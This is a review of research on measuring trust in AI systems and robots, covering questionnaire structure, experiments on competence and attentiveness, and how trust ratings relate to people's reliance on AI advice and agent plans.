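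A 2006 study by McKnight and Choudhury, described by Razin and Feigh, came close to the first of these tests. It compared a positively phrased trust survey with an equivalent negative one. The negative version may have been more sensitive, but the study gave too little information about the quality of its measures to confirm this. Razin and Feigh warn against accepting any factor that consists only of positive or only of negative items. They suggest reversing the order of the answer options instead of the wording of the items, which still catches people who agree with everything but seems to confuse fewer respondents.

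Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that phrasing could explain their result, but they defend it on theoretical grounds. Researchers who found a similar split in the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire about how easy a product is to use, recommended ignoring it because nobody had a theory in which usability and its opposite were separate things. Such theories do exist for trust. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann described trust as calm and distrust as more emotional, and thought they lead people to cope with uncertainty differently, by accepting a risk or by guarding against it. Schoorman, Mayer and Davis, who proposed the ability, benevolence and integrity model, disagreed in 2007. They argued that there is little point in separating opposites, and that studies of distrust had merely reversed the items of trust scales.

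Scharowski and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references. This person could have both high trust and high distrust in the same system. The example could equally show different levels of trust for two tasks, which a single trust scale would capture if the researcher asked about each task separately.

The advice to score trust and distrust separately is sound under both explanations. Averaging all twelve items hides distrust if it is a separate attitude, and using two scores loses little if it isn't. The stronger claim that people hold two distinct attitudes towards AI still needs evidence that doesn't depend on how the items are worded.

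### What 62 questionnaires have in common

A questionnaire with a clean structure can still have a misleading label. In a comparison published in its final form in 2024, Razin and Feigh collected 173 experiments published up to June 2021 and found 62 different trust questionnaires in them. In a third of the experiments, the researchers wrote their own questions. Razin and Feigh found no test of quality for 24 per cent of the questionnaires, and only Cronbach's alpha for another 24 per cent.

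Razin and Feigh then compared 25 questionnaires that divide trust into several parts. Researchers label these parts differently, so Razin and Feigh used the definitions and individual items to sort the parts into ten groups.

| Group | What the items are about | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-based trust | Doing the task well and reliably | 19 |
| Affective trust | Supporting the user's goals | 15 |
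| General trust | Trust, asked about directly | 14 |
| Shared mental model | How well user and system understand each other | 12 |
| Intention to use | Plans to use or depend on the system | 12 |
| Emotional response | Liking, comfort, warmth | 11 |
| Faith in technology | Attitudes to machines in general | 10 |
| Structural trust | Honesty, fairness, keeping to rules | 9 |
| Familiarity | Experience and reputation | 6 |
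| Situation normality | Resemblance to familiar situations | 6 |

Capability is the most common group, and it corresponds closely to cognitive trust. Razin and Feigh avoid the term "cognitive trust" because they think all trust depends on cognition. Legood, van der Werff and colleagues reviewed measures of cognition-based and affect-based trust between coworkers, and concluded that the measures do not fully capture either cognition or affect.

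In this table, "affective trust" means the expectation that a system will support one's goals, which is close to perceived value alignment. Most researchers use the term for trust based on warmth and closeness, which Razin and Feigh mostly put under emotional response. The shared mental model group covers ease of use, but it also includes some of what other researchers would call value understanding, such as whether the system seems to grasp the user's goals and preferences. Many trust questionnaires therefore already measure some perceived alignment, and their total scores will correlate with an alignment scale partly because of this overlap.

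Other labels are also used inconsistently. In one questionnaire "reliance" means an intention to use a machine, while Razin and Feigh classify "reliance" in another as structural trust. "Confidence" can mean a belief in a machine's competence or an intention to use it. In Muir's questionnaire "faith" is about a particular machine's future performance, but in a widely cited one by McKnight and colleagues it is about technology in general. A subscale called "capabilities of robots" turned out to measure how familiar people were with robots.

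The Jian scale has a related problem. Its designers asked people to judge how similar words were in relation to trust in general, between people and in machines, then based the final statements on the word clusters for trust between people. "Integrity" was grouped with "honour" in those clusters but not in the ones for machines, perhaps because people took a machine's integrity to mean that it was sound. Some respondents may therefore read "the system has integrity" as a moral judgement and others as a technical one. Razin and Feigh conclude that the scale mostly covers honesty and good intentions, yet researchers often use it to measure capability, and its scores correlate well with those of capability scales.

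The cognitive part of Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire for decision aids is more clearly defined, but the evidence for it is weak. They tested the 25 items on only 75 people. Their factor analysis produced five factors that did not match the five planned subscales, and reliability and technical competence had only two distinct questions each. Many items share phrases and sentence structure, which makes answers cluster regardless of what the items are about. A later test by other researchers found four factors.

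Razin and Feigh gave their top rating for both reliability and validity to only two of the twelve questionnaires they examined most closely, McKnight's and Körber's. But Körber's has flaws. Its items on understanding and on the developers' intentions merged into one factor, even though they are separate subscales in the questionnaire.

Razin and Feigh also combined the statistical results of 15 studies to see how the groups relate to each other. Capability-based trust had a partial correlation of .47 with general trust, after allowing for the other scores in the same analysis. The figures for structural trust (.40) and affective trust (.37) were only slightly lower, so overall trust does not seem to depend on competence alone. Affective and capability-based trust had a partial correlation of .66 with each other, but that figure comes from only two studies with very different results, and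 15 of the 29 relationships in the analysis come from a single study each. Although Razin and Feigh call the overall picture a consensus, its ten groups depend on how they read the items, and they note that some subscales fit more than one group.

### Separating competence from character

In 2023, Choung and colleagues published an eleven-item scale based on Mayer and colleagues' three-part model of ability, benevolence and integrity. When they analysed people's answers, benevolence and integrity merged into one component, which they called human-like trust. They called the ability component functionality trust.

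Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, used this scale in an experiment with 403 US adults. Participants read a short description of a new AI model, rated it and then debated with it. In the description, the developer was either American or Chinese, but everyone talked to the same OpenAI model, GPT-4o.

In a three-factor model, benevolence and integrity correlated at .966, so they shared about 93 per cent of their variance. Researchers normally expect a factor to be more strongly linked to its own items than to any other factor, but here the typical links to the items were only .814 for one factor and .899 for the other. The three-factor model also fitted hardly any better than a two-factor one (CFI .957 against .955). Liu and colleagues therefore treated benevolence and integrity as one factor and kept competence separate.

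The experiment also provided the kind of evidence that is missing for distrust, because one piece of information affected one score but not the other. People who believed that the model was Chinese gave it lower human-like trust, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but functionality trust was practically identical in the two groups. Averaging all eleven items would have produced a smaller difference and hidden which kind of trust it came from.

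However, the participants had very little information, because they rated the model before interacting with it. Both versions of the description praised its abilities in the same terms, which may have kept the functionality ratings equal, and neither helped readers tell goodwill from honesty. People who have seen an assistant be kind but untruthful might well distinguish the two.

A second scale supports the same division. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) found four factors. Two of them, competence and a combined factor for benevolence and integrity, correlated at .63. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) found only two factors, cognitive and affective trust.

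*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 items on 934 people who knew of generative AI. In the half of the data that the researchers used to look for factors, both integrity items and two of the three benevolence items grouped with competence. The third benevolence item grouped with the items about warmth and emotional understanding. Respondents seem to have thought of an honest, helpful chatbot as simply one that works well. The researchers removed the four integrity and benevolence items that had grouped with competence, so their final competence subscale separates competence from those qualities more clearly than respondents did.

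Their transparency-grounded trust subscale shows that phrasing can shape a positive factor too. All three items begin with "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could" and end with different kinds of explanation or evidence. The shared opening alone would make the answers similar. Agreement is also ambiguous, since a person who distrusts AI completely could agree strongly with all three. The subscale makes up a third of the overall trust score, yet when the researchers analysed the three subscales together, people with higher transparency scores used AI less often.

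Trust can also be hard to tell apart from judgements that researchers don't count as trust. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a study of AI translation, estimated a correlation of .871 between trust and how human-like the AI seemed, after adjusting for random error. Many researchers regard .85 or .90 as the highest correlation at which two measures can be called distinct. A model that treated trust and human-likeness as identical did fit the data significantly worse than one that kept them separate. But trust correlated less strongly with perceived intelligence (.705) than with human-likeness, so it would be a mistake to read this trust score as a measure of perceived competence.

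### Observers, altered wording and narrow samples

Much of this evidence comes from people who did not use the system they rated. Scharowski and colleagues showed participants videos, Liu and colleagues collected trust ratings after participants read a paragraph of text, and Shang and colleagues developed their scale with written scenarios. Lai and colleagues surveyed many regular users, but asked about generative AI tools in general rather than one each person knew. A first impression may have a simpler structure than a judgement based on months of use. Razin and Feigh give an example from online shopping. When researchers gave new users much of a trust questionnaire meant for experienced customers, the items separated less cleanly, and the factors seemed to influence each other in a different order.

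Researchers also keep changing the questions. According to Razin and Feigh, only 17 per cent of the studies that borrowed from existing questionnaires used one in full. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) is a typical recent example. It took 12 items from Schaefer's scale and 9 from another robot questionnaire, adapted them to a conversational task, and checked their internal consistency with the same participants. The nine items had an alpha of .95, which shows that participants' answers to them were closely related. The answers would also be closely related if the new wording had made all nine items measure how pleasant the robot was to talk to.

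The samples are narrow as well. The word clusters behind the Jian scale came from 30 students. Scharowski and colleagues recruited US residents through Prolific, and so did Liu and colleagues. In Liu and colleagues' sample, 53 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with about 37 per cent of the US population. Lai and colleagues' respondents were 29 years old on average, and two-thirds had a degree. Translation is also a problem, because speakers of different languages may not see the same words as opposites. The range of systems is limited too. Scharowski and colleagues tested their two factors on a chatbot that answered trivia and a car that somebody else was riding in, and neither made decisions on the participant's behalf.

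## How competence and attentiveness each change cognitive trust

Manor and colleagues found in three experiments that a robot's performance and its attentiveness both changed cognitive trust. They varied attentiveness in the first experiment, performance in the second, and both in the third, where attentiveness had the larger effect. The effect of attentiveness is unexpected if cognitive trust is a belief about ability, because a robot's mistakes should then lower trust and its friendliness should make no difference.

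### One cause at a time

The first two experiments used a simple robot that looks like a desk lamp. Manor, Parush and Erel (2024), in *Attentiveness*, had people tell it about their plans for the future. The robot leaned and gazed towards some people as they spoke, and was inattentive to others. People who met the attentive robot reported more affective trust and more cognitive trust, and they stayed closer to it. Anzabi and Umemuro had found the same with a humanoid robot that listened with apparent empathy.

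No participant in the lamp experiment had seen the robot do anything difficult. Some explained that a robot able to pay attention could probably handle complex tasks too, which is a fair guess without other evidence.

The second experiment gave students direct evidence of a robot's ability. In *Trust Interplay* (2025), Manor, Parush and Erel had 30 students solve 12 Raven's matrices, puzzles that show a grid of shapes with one missing. The robot sat beside each student and scanned the screen. For ten students it always pressed the right one of four answer buttons, for ten it pressed a wrong one on eight puzzles, and for ten it never answered. After each puzzle, the screen showed whether the student and the robot had been right.

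Students who had the perfect robot reported more cognitive trust than those who had the error-prone one (p = .004, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect). Seven of the ten students with the perfect robot said they would trust its solution to a difficult task, compared with one of the ten with the error-prone robot and two of the ten who had seen no answers. Affective trust was about the same in all three groups. Only one of the 30 students would have trusted the robot to be there for them when they needed support.

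That last result is weak evidence that performance doesn't change affective trust. With ten people per group, an experiment has a good chance of detecting only very large differences, about 1.3 standard deviations or more. Affective trust was also so low that mistakes could hardly have reduced it. The researchers reply that it had room to rise, and that the same robot had raised it by being attentive. The third experiment was larger and also found no effect of performance on affective trust.

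### A robotic dog that made mistakes

In the third experiment, Manor and colleagues paired each of 80 students with a 15-kilogram robotic dog. Student and dog took turns searching an outdoor area for ten cubes, five of which carried symbols needed to decode a short message. A hidden researcher controlled the dog, which behaved in one of four ways. A competent dog found useful cubes, while an error-prone one found only one and otherwise stopped at useless cubes or found nothing. An attentive dog followed the student, did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head when the cube was useless. An inattentive dog kept its distance and did not react.

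The pair then moved on to nine Raven's matrices on a large physical board. For each puzzle, the dog stood next to its chosen answer before the student answered. The dog was right on the first three puzzles, which were easy, and wrong on the fourth, fifth, sixth, eighth and ninth. The researchers had told the students that the dog was still learning and might make mistakes, and they didn't reveal any correct answers.

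Their behavioural measure of cognitive trust was the share of those five puzzles on which the student chose the same wrong answer as the dog. Puzzles the dog got right can't be used this way, because a student who agrees with a correct answer may have worked it out alone. After the puzzles, the students filled in the adapted McAllister questionnaire.

The researchers analysed both measures with F statistics, which compare differences between groups with variation within them. On the questionnaire, attentiveness had a much larger effect on cognitive trust (F = 34.04) than competence did (F = 6.76). The effect of attentiveness also depended on competence (interaction F = 12.96, p < .001). Attentiveness made no significant difference when the dog was competent, but a large difference when it made mistakes.

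If each group had 20 students, these F values also determine how far apart the four averages were. The table shows how many standard deviations each group's average was above the lowest, and the share of students who expressed high cognitive trust in interviews.

| Dog | Cognitive trust above lowest group | High trust in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, attentive | 1.9 | 72% |
| Competent, inattentive | 1.4 | 68% |
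| Error-prone, attentive | 2.1 | 68% |
| Error-prone, inattentive | 0 | 30% |

The attentive dog that kept making mistakes scored slightly higher than the attentive dog that made none, although the differences among the top three groups were not significant. The design of the search may have helped it, because an error-prone dog left the student to find most of the useful cubes, which gave an attentive one more successes to celebrate.

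The students' choices on the puzzles followed a similar pattern, but less clearly (interaction F = 4.61, p = .035). Students whose dog had searched badly copied more of its wrong answers if it had been attentive, and this key comparison was at the usual threshold for significance (p = .05). Students whose dog had searched well copied it about equally often whether or not it had been attentive. Neither competence nor attentiveness had a significant overall effect on copying.

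### Changed beliefs or imprecise items

One explanation is that attentiveness changed what students believed about the dog's ability. Another is that they thought no better of its ability, but the questionnaire also measured how much they liked it.

The questionnaire results give some support to the second explanation. Attentiveness had a larger effect on the cognitive score than on the affective one (F = 19.8), which would be surprising if the cognitive items measured only competence. The dog's search performance also had a much clearer effect on students' ratings on a separate competence scale (F = 21.65) than on cognitive trust. An appealing dog could also score higher on the cognitive items about reputation and following advice without seeming more capable. One student trusted the dog "not because it's always right" but because they felt they could count on it.

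The copied answers are the best evidence for the first explanation, since the wording of a questionnaire can't affect which puzzle answer a student picks. If attentiveness had only inflated the ratings, students should have copied the two error-prone dogs equally often. Some students also said they had inferred ability from attentiveness. One said the dog had "sensed me" and took this as a sign of how sophisticated it was.

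That student had a point, because the dog had to tell useful cubes from useless ones to know when to dance and when to hang its head. It needed the same skill for its own searches, so its attentive behaviour was also evidence of competence. A cleaner experiment would have the dog follow the student and react warmly to every cube, useful or not.

The competence ratings could help decide between the explanations, because a change in beliefs should affect them too. Manor and colleagues report only how the ratings varied with search performance. Competent dogs averaged 7.03 on a nine-point scale, and error-prone dogs averaged 5.5. With the spreads they report, those averages would give an F of only about 10 if performance were the only influence in the analysis. The published value of 21.65 is possible if attentiveness accounted for much of the remaining variation, but it could also be a reporting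 error.

The behavioural evidence has its own weaknesses. With 20 students per group and five puzzles each, every average is based on about 100 choices, so a few students who copied everything could produce a borderline result. People can also follow advice they doubt, perhaps out of pity for a struggling partner. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites evidence that warmth makes uncertain people more likely to accept an AI's answers, and these students may have been uncertain because the puzzles got harder and they received no feedback.

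All four groups heard that the dog was still learning, so that alone can't explain the differences between them. But it gave students an excuse for the dog's mistakes, and those with an attentive dog seem to have used that excuse more. Some students compared the dog's errors to their own. People may be less forgiving of a robot that a company sells as a finished product.

The hidden operator who controlled the dog had to know which version to play and may have varied its behaviour in unplanned ways. The students were also responding partly to the operator's timing and understanding of the scene, so the experiment can't show whether a robot acting on its own would earn the same trust.

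*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) measured beliefs about ability more directly. In this experiment, 58 people talked to Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, history, healthy living or relationships. Hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence to one of three levels each, and every participant tried all nine combinations. Going from the lowest to the highest competence raised trust by 2.31 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.60. Warmth also raised the chatbot's rated competence by 0.40 points.

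A friendly manner can therefore change beliefs about ability, though here it changed them far less than real competence did. There was no sign of the compensation found with the dog, as warmth added about the same amount of trust whether the chatbot was competent or not (p = .90 for the interaction).

Another 57 people talked to versions that varied in two kinds of empathy. Instructions to show that the AI understood the user's state of mind raised rated competence by 0.80 points and trust by 0.50, but instructions to share the user's feelings had no significant effect on either. Seeming to understand someone may raise cognitive trust more than seeming to care about them. The robotic dog did both, since it tracked what the student had found and acted happy or disappointed about it.

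### When friendliness did not help

Two other robot experiments from 2026 found that friendliness did not make up for mistakes. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* (Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 engineering students. Thirty used a robot arm that fetched coloured cubes, and 29 used a wheeled robot that visited rooms to find letters. Each student tried a polite and a strict version of the robot, with and without errors. The polite version greeted students on a screen and let them choose the next cube or room, while the strict version only gave instructions. After each version, students rated their enjoyment, satisfaction and trust, with two statements for each. They rated the strict robot that worked properly above the polite one that made mistakes.

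But the polite robot made worse mistakes. The strict arm sometimes brought the cubes in an inconvenient order, while the polite arm sometimes brought a different colour from the one the student had just clicked. Ignoring the student's choice isn't very polite, so this version may have failed at both competence and politeness. The students could also compare all four versions directly, whereas each student in the dog experiment met only one.

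Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied 50 men who talked with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. With half of them, Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact, while with the other half it said the same things without moving. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the tasks. In one, participants chose the most useful item for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper then argued for a different one. The researchers counted how often people changed their minds to agree with Pepper.

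The robot Pepper behaved well in the first two rounds and badly in the third. Reported trust then fell sharply for both versions, including the expressive one, and the robot's influence on decisions dropped by more than half. People's distrust of the expressive version was also more closely linked to signs that they were treating its errors as social offences, such as activity in brain areas used to work out other people's intentions.

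Pepper's mistakes were interrupting people, asking them to repeat themselves, making irrelevant remarks and giving illogical reasons. These errors undermined its attentiveness as well as its competence, because a robot that interrupts is not paying attention, even if it nods. The error-prone dog, by contrast, searched badly but stayed attentive throughout.

Pepper also failed only after two good rounds, while the dog made mistakes from the start, after a warning. Manor and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Desai and colleagues in which trust fell further when a reliable robot began to fail than when a robot was unreliable all along. Attentiveness may therefore compensate for poor performance only when people expect mistakes and the mistakes don't seem inconsiderate. Nobody has tested both conditions in a single experiment.

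### Trust over three conversations

*What's on your mind?* (Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trust in a robot develops in the order McAllister expected between colleagues, with cognitive trust first and affective trust later. In the study, 40 people, mostly students and recent graduates, talked to a social robot called Navel.

Each participant had three conversations of four to five minutes with the robot Navel. In each conversation, the participant described a personal concern and drew a card from a fictional fortune-telling deck. Navel then interpreted the card's symbols and asked how they related to the concern. The robot followed a script, but an OpenAI language model generated some of its replies. For half of the participants, it was warm and expressive, used their name and referred back to earlier topics. For the others, it kept a neutral face and spoke formally.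 Everyone filled in a version of the cognitive and affective trust questionnaire after each conversation.

Cognitive trust did not change significantly over the three rounds (p = .093), but average affective trust rose significantly, from 4.51 after the first conversation to 4.86 after the third (p = .010). The warm robot earned more affective trust than the neutral one (5.07 against 4.36, p = .009). Its advantage in cognitive trust was smaller and not statistically significant (4.63 against 4.30, p = .087). This difference is in the same direction as in Manor and colleagues' experiments, but 20 people per group are too few to settle whether the effect is real.

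Ning and colleagues conclude that cognitive trust develops early and affective trust more gradually. The results are compatible with this but don't establish it. Nobody rated the robot before the first conversation, so the flat cognitive trust ratings could mean that people formed a judgement within five minutes or that they kept the opinion they arrived with. Affective trust also appeared early, and was already about as high as cognitive trust after one conversation. The overall tests for change over time gave fairly similar results for the two kinds of trust (F = 2.45 for cognitive and 3.51 for affective), and the researchers did not directly test whether one grew faster than the other.

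The robot's competence stayed the same throughout, so participants had little reason to revise their view of it. Its competence was also hard to judge, because a made-up fortune-telling card has no correct reading. Participants who trusted the cards more also reported more cognitive trust in the robot. All participants drew the same cards in the same order, so a particularly engaging third card could have produced some of the rise in affective trust.

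Participants also rated how certain they were of their trust ratings, from 0 to 100 per cent. Certainty about both kinds of trust rose significantly between the first and second conversations and then levelled off. At the end, 13 participants said their cognitive trust had stayed much the same, and seven said it had grown as they became more familiar with the interaction and more confident in what Navel could do.

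## What trust ratings predict about reliance

Ning and colleagues measured what people thought of a robot but didn't ask them to make decisions with its help. Designers and employers usually care more about those decisions, including whether people will follow a system's advice and notice when it is wrong. Trust ratings predict some of this behavior. People who report more trust than others rely on a machine only slightly more, but the same person accepts an AI's advice much more often when their trust is high than when it is low. People also accept more bad advice when their trust is high.

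### Counting reliance

Reliance intentions are the easiest outcome to collect because researchers only have to ask. On Lyons and Guznov's Reliance Intention Scale, people rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Trusting Robocop* quotes one of them, "I would rely on the robot without hesitation". *No Evidence for an Effect of the Smell of Hexanal on Trust* quotes another, which is about wanting a good way to monitor the robot's decisions, so agreeing with it suggests less willingness to rely on the robot. Cronbach's alpha was .83 in the original study and .92 and .96 in these two.

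Behaviour is harder to score. Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of AI Reliance*, describe the usual measures. The simplest is the agreement rate, the share of all decisions in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. It overstates reliance, because two parties who know the same fact will agree without either depending on the other. Many experiments therefore have people answer a question alone, look at the AI's advice and then answer again. Researchers can then set aside the questions on which the person and the AI agreed from the start and calculate three rates from the rest:

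- switch rate = switches to the AI's answer / all disagreements
- over-reliance = switches when the AI was wrong / disagreements in which the AI was wrong
- under-reliance = refusals to switch when the AI was right / disagreements in which the AI was right

Suppose someone answers 50 two-option questions and at first disagrees with the AI on 20 of them. The AI is right on 12 of those, and the person is right on the other 8.

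| | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the AI's answer | 9 | 6 |
| Keeps own answer | 3 | 2 |

The switch rate is 15 / 20, or 75 per cent. Under-reliance is 3 / 12, or 25 per cent, and over-reliance is 6 / 8, or 75 per cent, so the person keeps only two of the eight answers they had right. They end up with 11 correct answers out of 20, which is better than the 8 they had alone but worse than the 12 they would have got by always copying the AI. They switched in three-quarters of cases whether the AI was right or wrong, so nothing suggests they could tell good advice from bad, even though the overall switch rate looks like healthy cooperation.

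Another person might switch in all 12 cases where the AI was right and in 3 of the 8 where it was wrong. This person's switch rate would also be 75 per cent, but they would answer 17 of these 20 questions correctly. The agreement rate is even less informative. Including the 30 questions on which each person agreed with the AI from the start, both end up agreeing with it on 45 of 50, or 90 per cent.

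Some tasks call for other measures. When the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a lecturer expects marking to take 10 hours, an AI estimates 20, and the lecturer settles on 14, the weight of advice is 4 / 10, or .4. A value of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely.

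Researchers need two rates to describe how people use a warning system, because people may respond differently to an alarm and to its absence. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* measured how often people rejected a bag when a diagnostic aid reported a forbidden object, and how often they passed a bag when it reported none. Neither rate depends on whether the aid was right. If the aid flags 40 bags and a screener rejects 30, the first rate is 75 per cent. Researchers in this field call the first rate "compliance" and use "reliance" only for the second, which is narrower than the word's usual meaning.

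Raees and Papangelis's review excludes studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, because these measures can't show whether reliance was appropriate. The 22 experiments they included use three different conceptions of appropriate reliance, and no more than ten use the same one, so their results are hard to compare. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, so the results mostly describe people who lack the expertise to catch an AI's mistakes.

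### Trusting people and sceptical people behave much alike

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust ratings and reliance, which they call dependence. The average correlation between the two across people was quite low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily rely on it more.

Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, includes an earlier review of the same question. It lists 25 correlations from ten papers published between 1992 and 2022. They range from −.23 to .71, and eight are negative. Patton reports a weighted average of .15, which means that trust and reliance share about 2 per cent of their variance. Weighting the listed correlations by sample size gives about .16.

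Both ends of this wide range come from tiny samples, with the correlation of .71 based on six people and the one of −.23 on 18. The average depends heavily on one 2020 paper by Chien and colleagues, which supplies about half of the total sample. Its five correlations run from .09 to .44. Patton also notes that one paper reported a significant correlation but gave no figure for a non-significant one, so the true average may be a little lower.

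Random error must account for some of the weakness of the correlation between trust ratings and reliance. A few dozen decisions give a rough estimate of how much someone tends to rely on a machine, and a trust questionnaire is imperfect too. If the trust scores had a reliability of .90 and the behavioural scores .50, correcting for both would raise a correlation of .15 to .15 / √(.90 × .50), or about .22. That is still far too small for researchers to treat reliance as a stand-in for trust, which Patton says many do.

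Trust ratings can also fail to predict reliance among professionals. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 active-duty military aviators on a multitasking computer simulation. Each aviator completed four trials and could hand over any of four subtasks to automation, which was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. They rated their general tendency to trust technology beforehand and filled in the Jian scale after each trial. Neither score predicted how they used the automation (all p > .48). With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship, but it would probably have detected a strong one.

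Trust ratings predict how much people monitor automation somewhat better than how much they use it. In the studies on Patton's list that tracked eye movements, trust had an average correlation of −.31 with how much people looked at the automation, so those who trusted it more tended to check it less. This average comes from only three correlations, in samples of 35 people or fewer. It makes sense that checking would follow trust more closely than use does, since a glance takes little effort and people can decide how often to check the machine even when they have no real choice about using it.

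### The same person on a better or worse day

Trust and reliance can correlate weakly across people even when each person's reliance changes with their trust. In an invented example, four lecturers use an AI mail assistant for one month in which it works well and another in which it makes mistakes. They rate their trust in it from 0 to 10, and the software logs how many of the assistant's replies they send without checking.

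| Lecturer | Trust, good month | Sent unchecked | Trust, bad month | Sent unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 80% | 7 | 60% |
| Ben | 7 | 40% | 5 | 20% |
| Chloe | 6 | 40% | 4 | 20% |
| Dev | 4 | 80% | 2 | 60% |

In each month, the correlation between trust and reliance across the four lecturers is exactly zero. Yet each lecturer's trust fell by two points in the bad month, and the share of replies they sent unchecked fell by 20 percentage points. Dev has 300 students and no time to read drafts, so he relies heavily on an assistant he doesn't much trust. Ben trusts it more but gets little mail and likes writing his own replies. These stable differences hide the effect of trust in comparisons between lecturers, but they cancel out when a researcher compares the same lecturer across months.

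People also use rating scales differently, so Ana might give a 7 and Ben a 5 when they hold the same opinion. And if everyone in a study uses the same machine with the same record, their trust may vary too little to have a visible effect on reliance.

Experiments that change a machine's reliability avoid much of this problem, because they compare average trust and average reliance between conditions. Patton and Wickens examined these experiments separately and found that higher reliability raised both, but trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance. Someone who improved a system and tracked only the ratings would therefore overestimate the change in behaviour, although "twice as fast" depends on how one converts ratings and rates of use to a common scale.

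These experiments can't establish that trust caused the extra reliance. People who see a machine succeed more often might rate it higher and also use it more, without one leading to the other. Patton cites several analyses in which trust statistically accounted for part of the link between reliability and use. Those results are consistent with trust affecting use, but the experimenters controlled only the machine's reliability.

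### From one decision to the next

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) measured trust much closer to the behaviour it was supposed to predict. In their first study, 60 people with at least an undergraduate degree answered two-option school science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, choosing among four conditions. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the correct one. Then they rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task. The question is about usefulness, so the rating mostly reflects cognitive trust.

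The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control how often it was right. The doctors and half of the other participants worked with a version that was right 71 per cent of the time. The remaining participants worked with an overconfident version that was right 64 per cent of the time. Without help, the doctors were right 74 per cent of the time and the others 67 per cent, so the AI was not clearly better than the people it advised.

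Srinivasan and Thomason took the cases in which a person initially disagreed with the AI and sorted them by the trust rating the person had given after the previous problem. People switched to the AI's answer more often when their trust was higher, with correlations between .796 and .949 in the three groups. Under-reliance was highest when trust was below 5, and over-reliance was highest at 9 and 10. The doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent otherwise. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise.

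Correlations of .8 or .9 are compatible with Patton and Wickens's results because the two sets of figures measure different things. Srinivasan and Thomason correlated trust levels with the average switch rate at each level, and averaging removes most of the variation between single decisions. Suppose the switch rate rose steadily from 30 per cent at a trust rating of 0 to 60 per cent at a rating of 10, with equally many decisions at each rating. The eleven averages would correlate perfectly with trust, but the correlation between trust and individual decisions would be only .19. Trust can therefore make a real difference to how often people accept advice and still predict individual decisions poorly.

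The analysis also pools everyone's decisions, so part of the pattern may reflect differences between people rather than changes within them. For example, most of the low ratings may come from people who distrust the AI throughout. Ability could also explain some of the pattern, since a doctor who is better than the AI has good reason both to trust it less and to keep their own diagnosis. Comparing each person's decisions after unusually high and unusually low ratings would separate these possibilities. Because people gave each rating before making the decision, the ratings can't be justifications made up afterward.

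Even taken at face value, the results show that trust mainly affects how much advice people accept and does little to help them choose which advice to accept. As trust rises, people accept more correct answers and more wrong ones. For their reliance to become more appropriate, they need something other than trust to help them tell correct answers from wrong ones.

In further experiments, again with 30 people per condition for the science questions and 20 doctors per condition for the diagnoses, Srinivasan and Thomason varied the AI's behaviour according to users' trust. When trust was 4 or lower, the AI gave reasons for its answer, and under-reliance at those times fell by 13 to 31 per cent. When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, and over-reliance fell by 10 to 23 per cent. A compulsory ten-second pause at high trust also helped, but a message at low trust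 that the AI was "thinking" did not.

A repeat of the experiment used a working language model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with 30 people in each of two groups. When trust was low, under-reliance was 44.4 per cent with the added explanations and 65.1 per cent without them. When trust was high, over-reliance was 42.4 per cent with counter-arguments and 56.4 per cent without them. People who report similar trust can therefore rely on the same system to quite different degrees, depending on what it shows them when they decide.

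The AI in these experiments used trust ratings that users had just reported, but most products would have to estimate trust. The researchers tried several ways of doing this from the record of an interaction, such as using the AI's accuracy over the last five problems, and tested them on 30 new sessions. The best estimate correlated with reported trust at .51, and none was good at identifying moments of very high or very low trust.

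### Plans that look right

Someone who hands a whole task to an AI agent has to judge a plan with many steps, where a flaw is easier to miss. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and an agent that ran on GPT-3.5. The agent wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights, and then carried it out in a simulation with no real money or bookings. Three of the six initial plans were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans. Among both those who could and those who couldn't, about half could approve or correct the agent's individual actions.

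For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who could not edit the plans, 79 to 97 per cent trusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and on whether they could correct the agent's actions, while 81 to 97 per cent trusted the correct ones. Across all participants and tasks, trust in a plan was almost unrelated to its quality (rank correlation .06). Every plan was neatly numbered and covered most of what the user asked for, so even the flawed ones looked finished.

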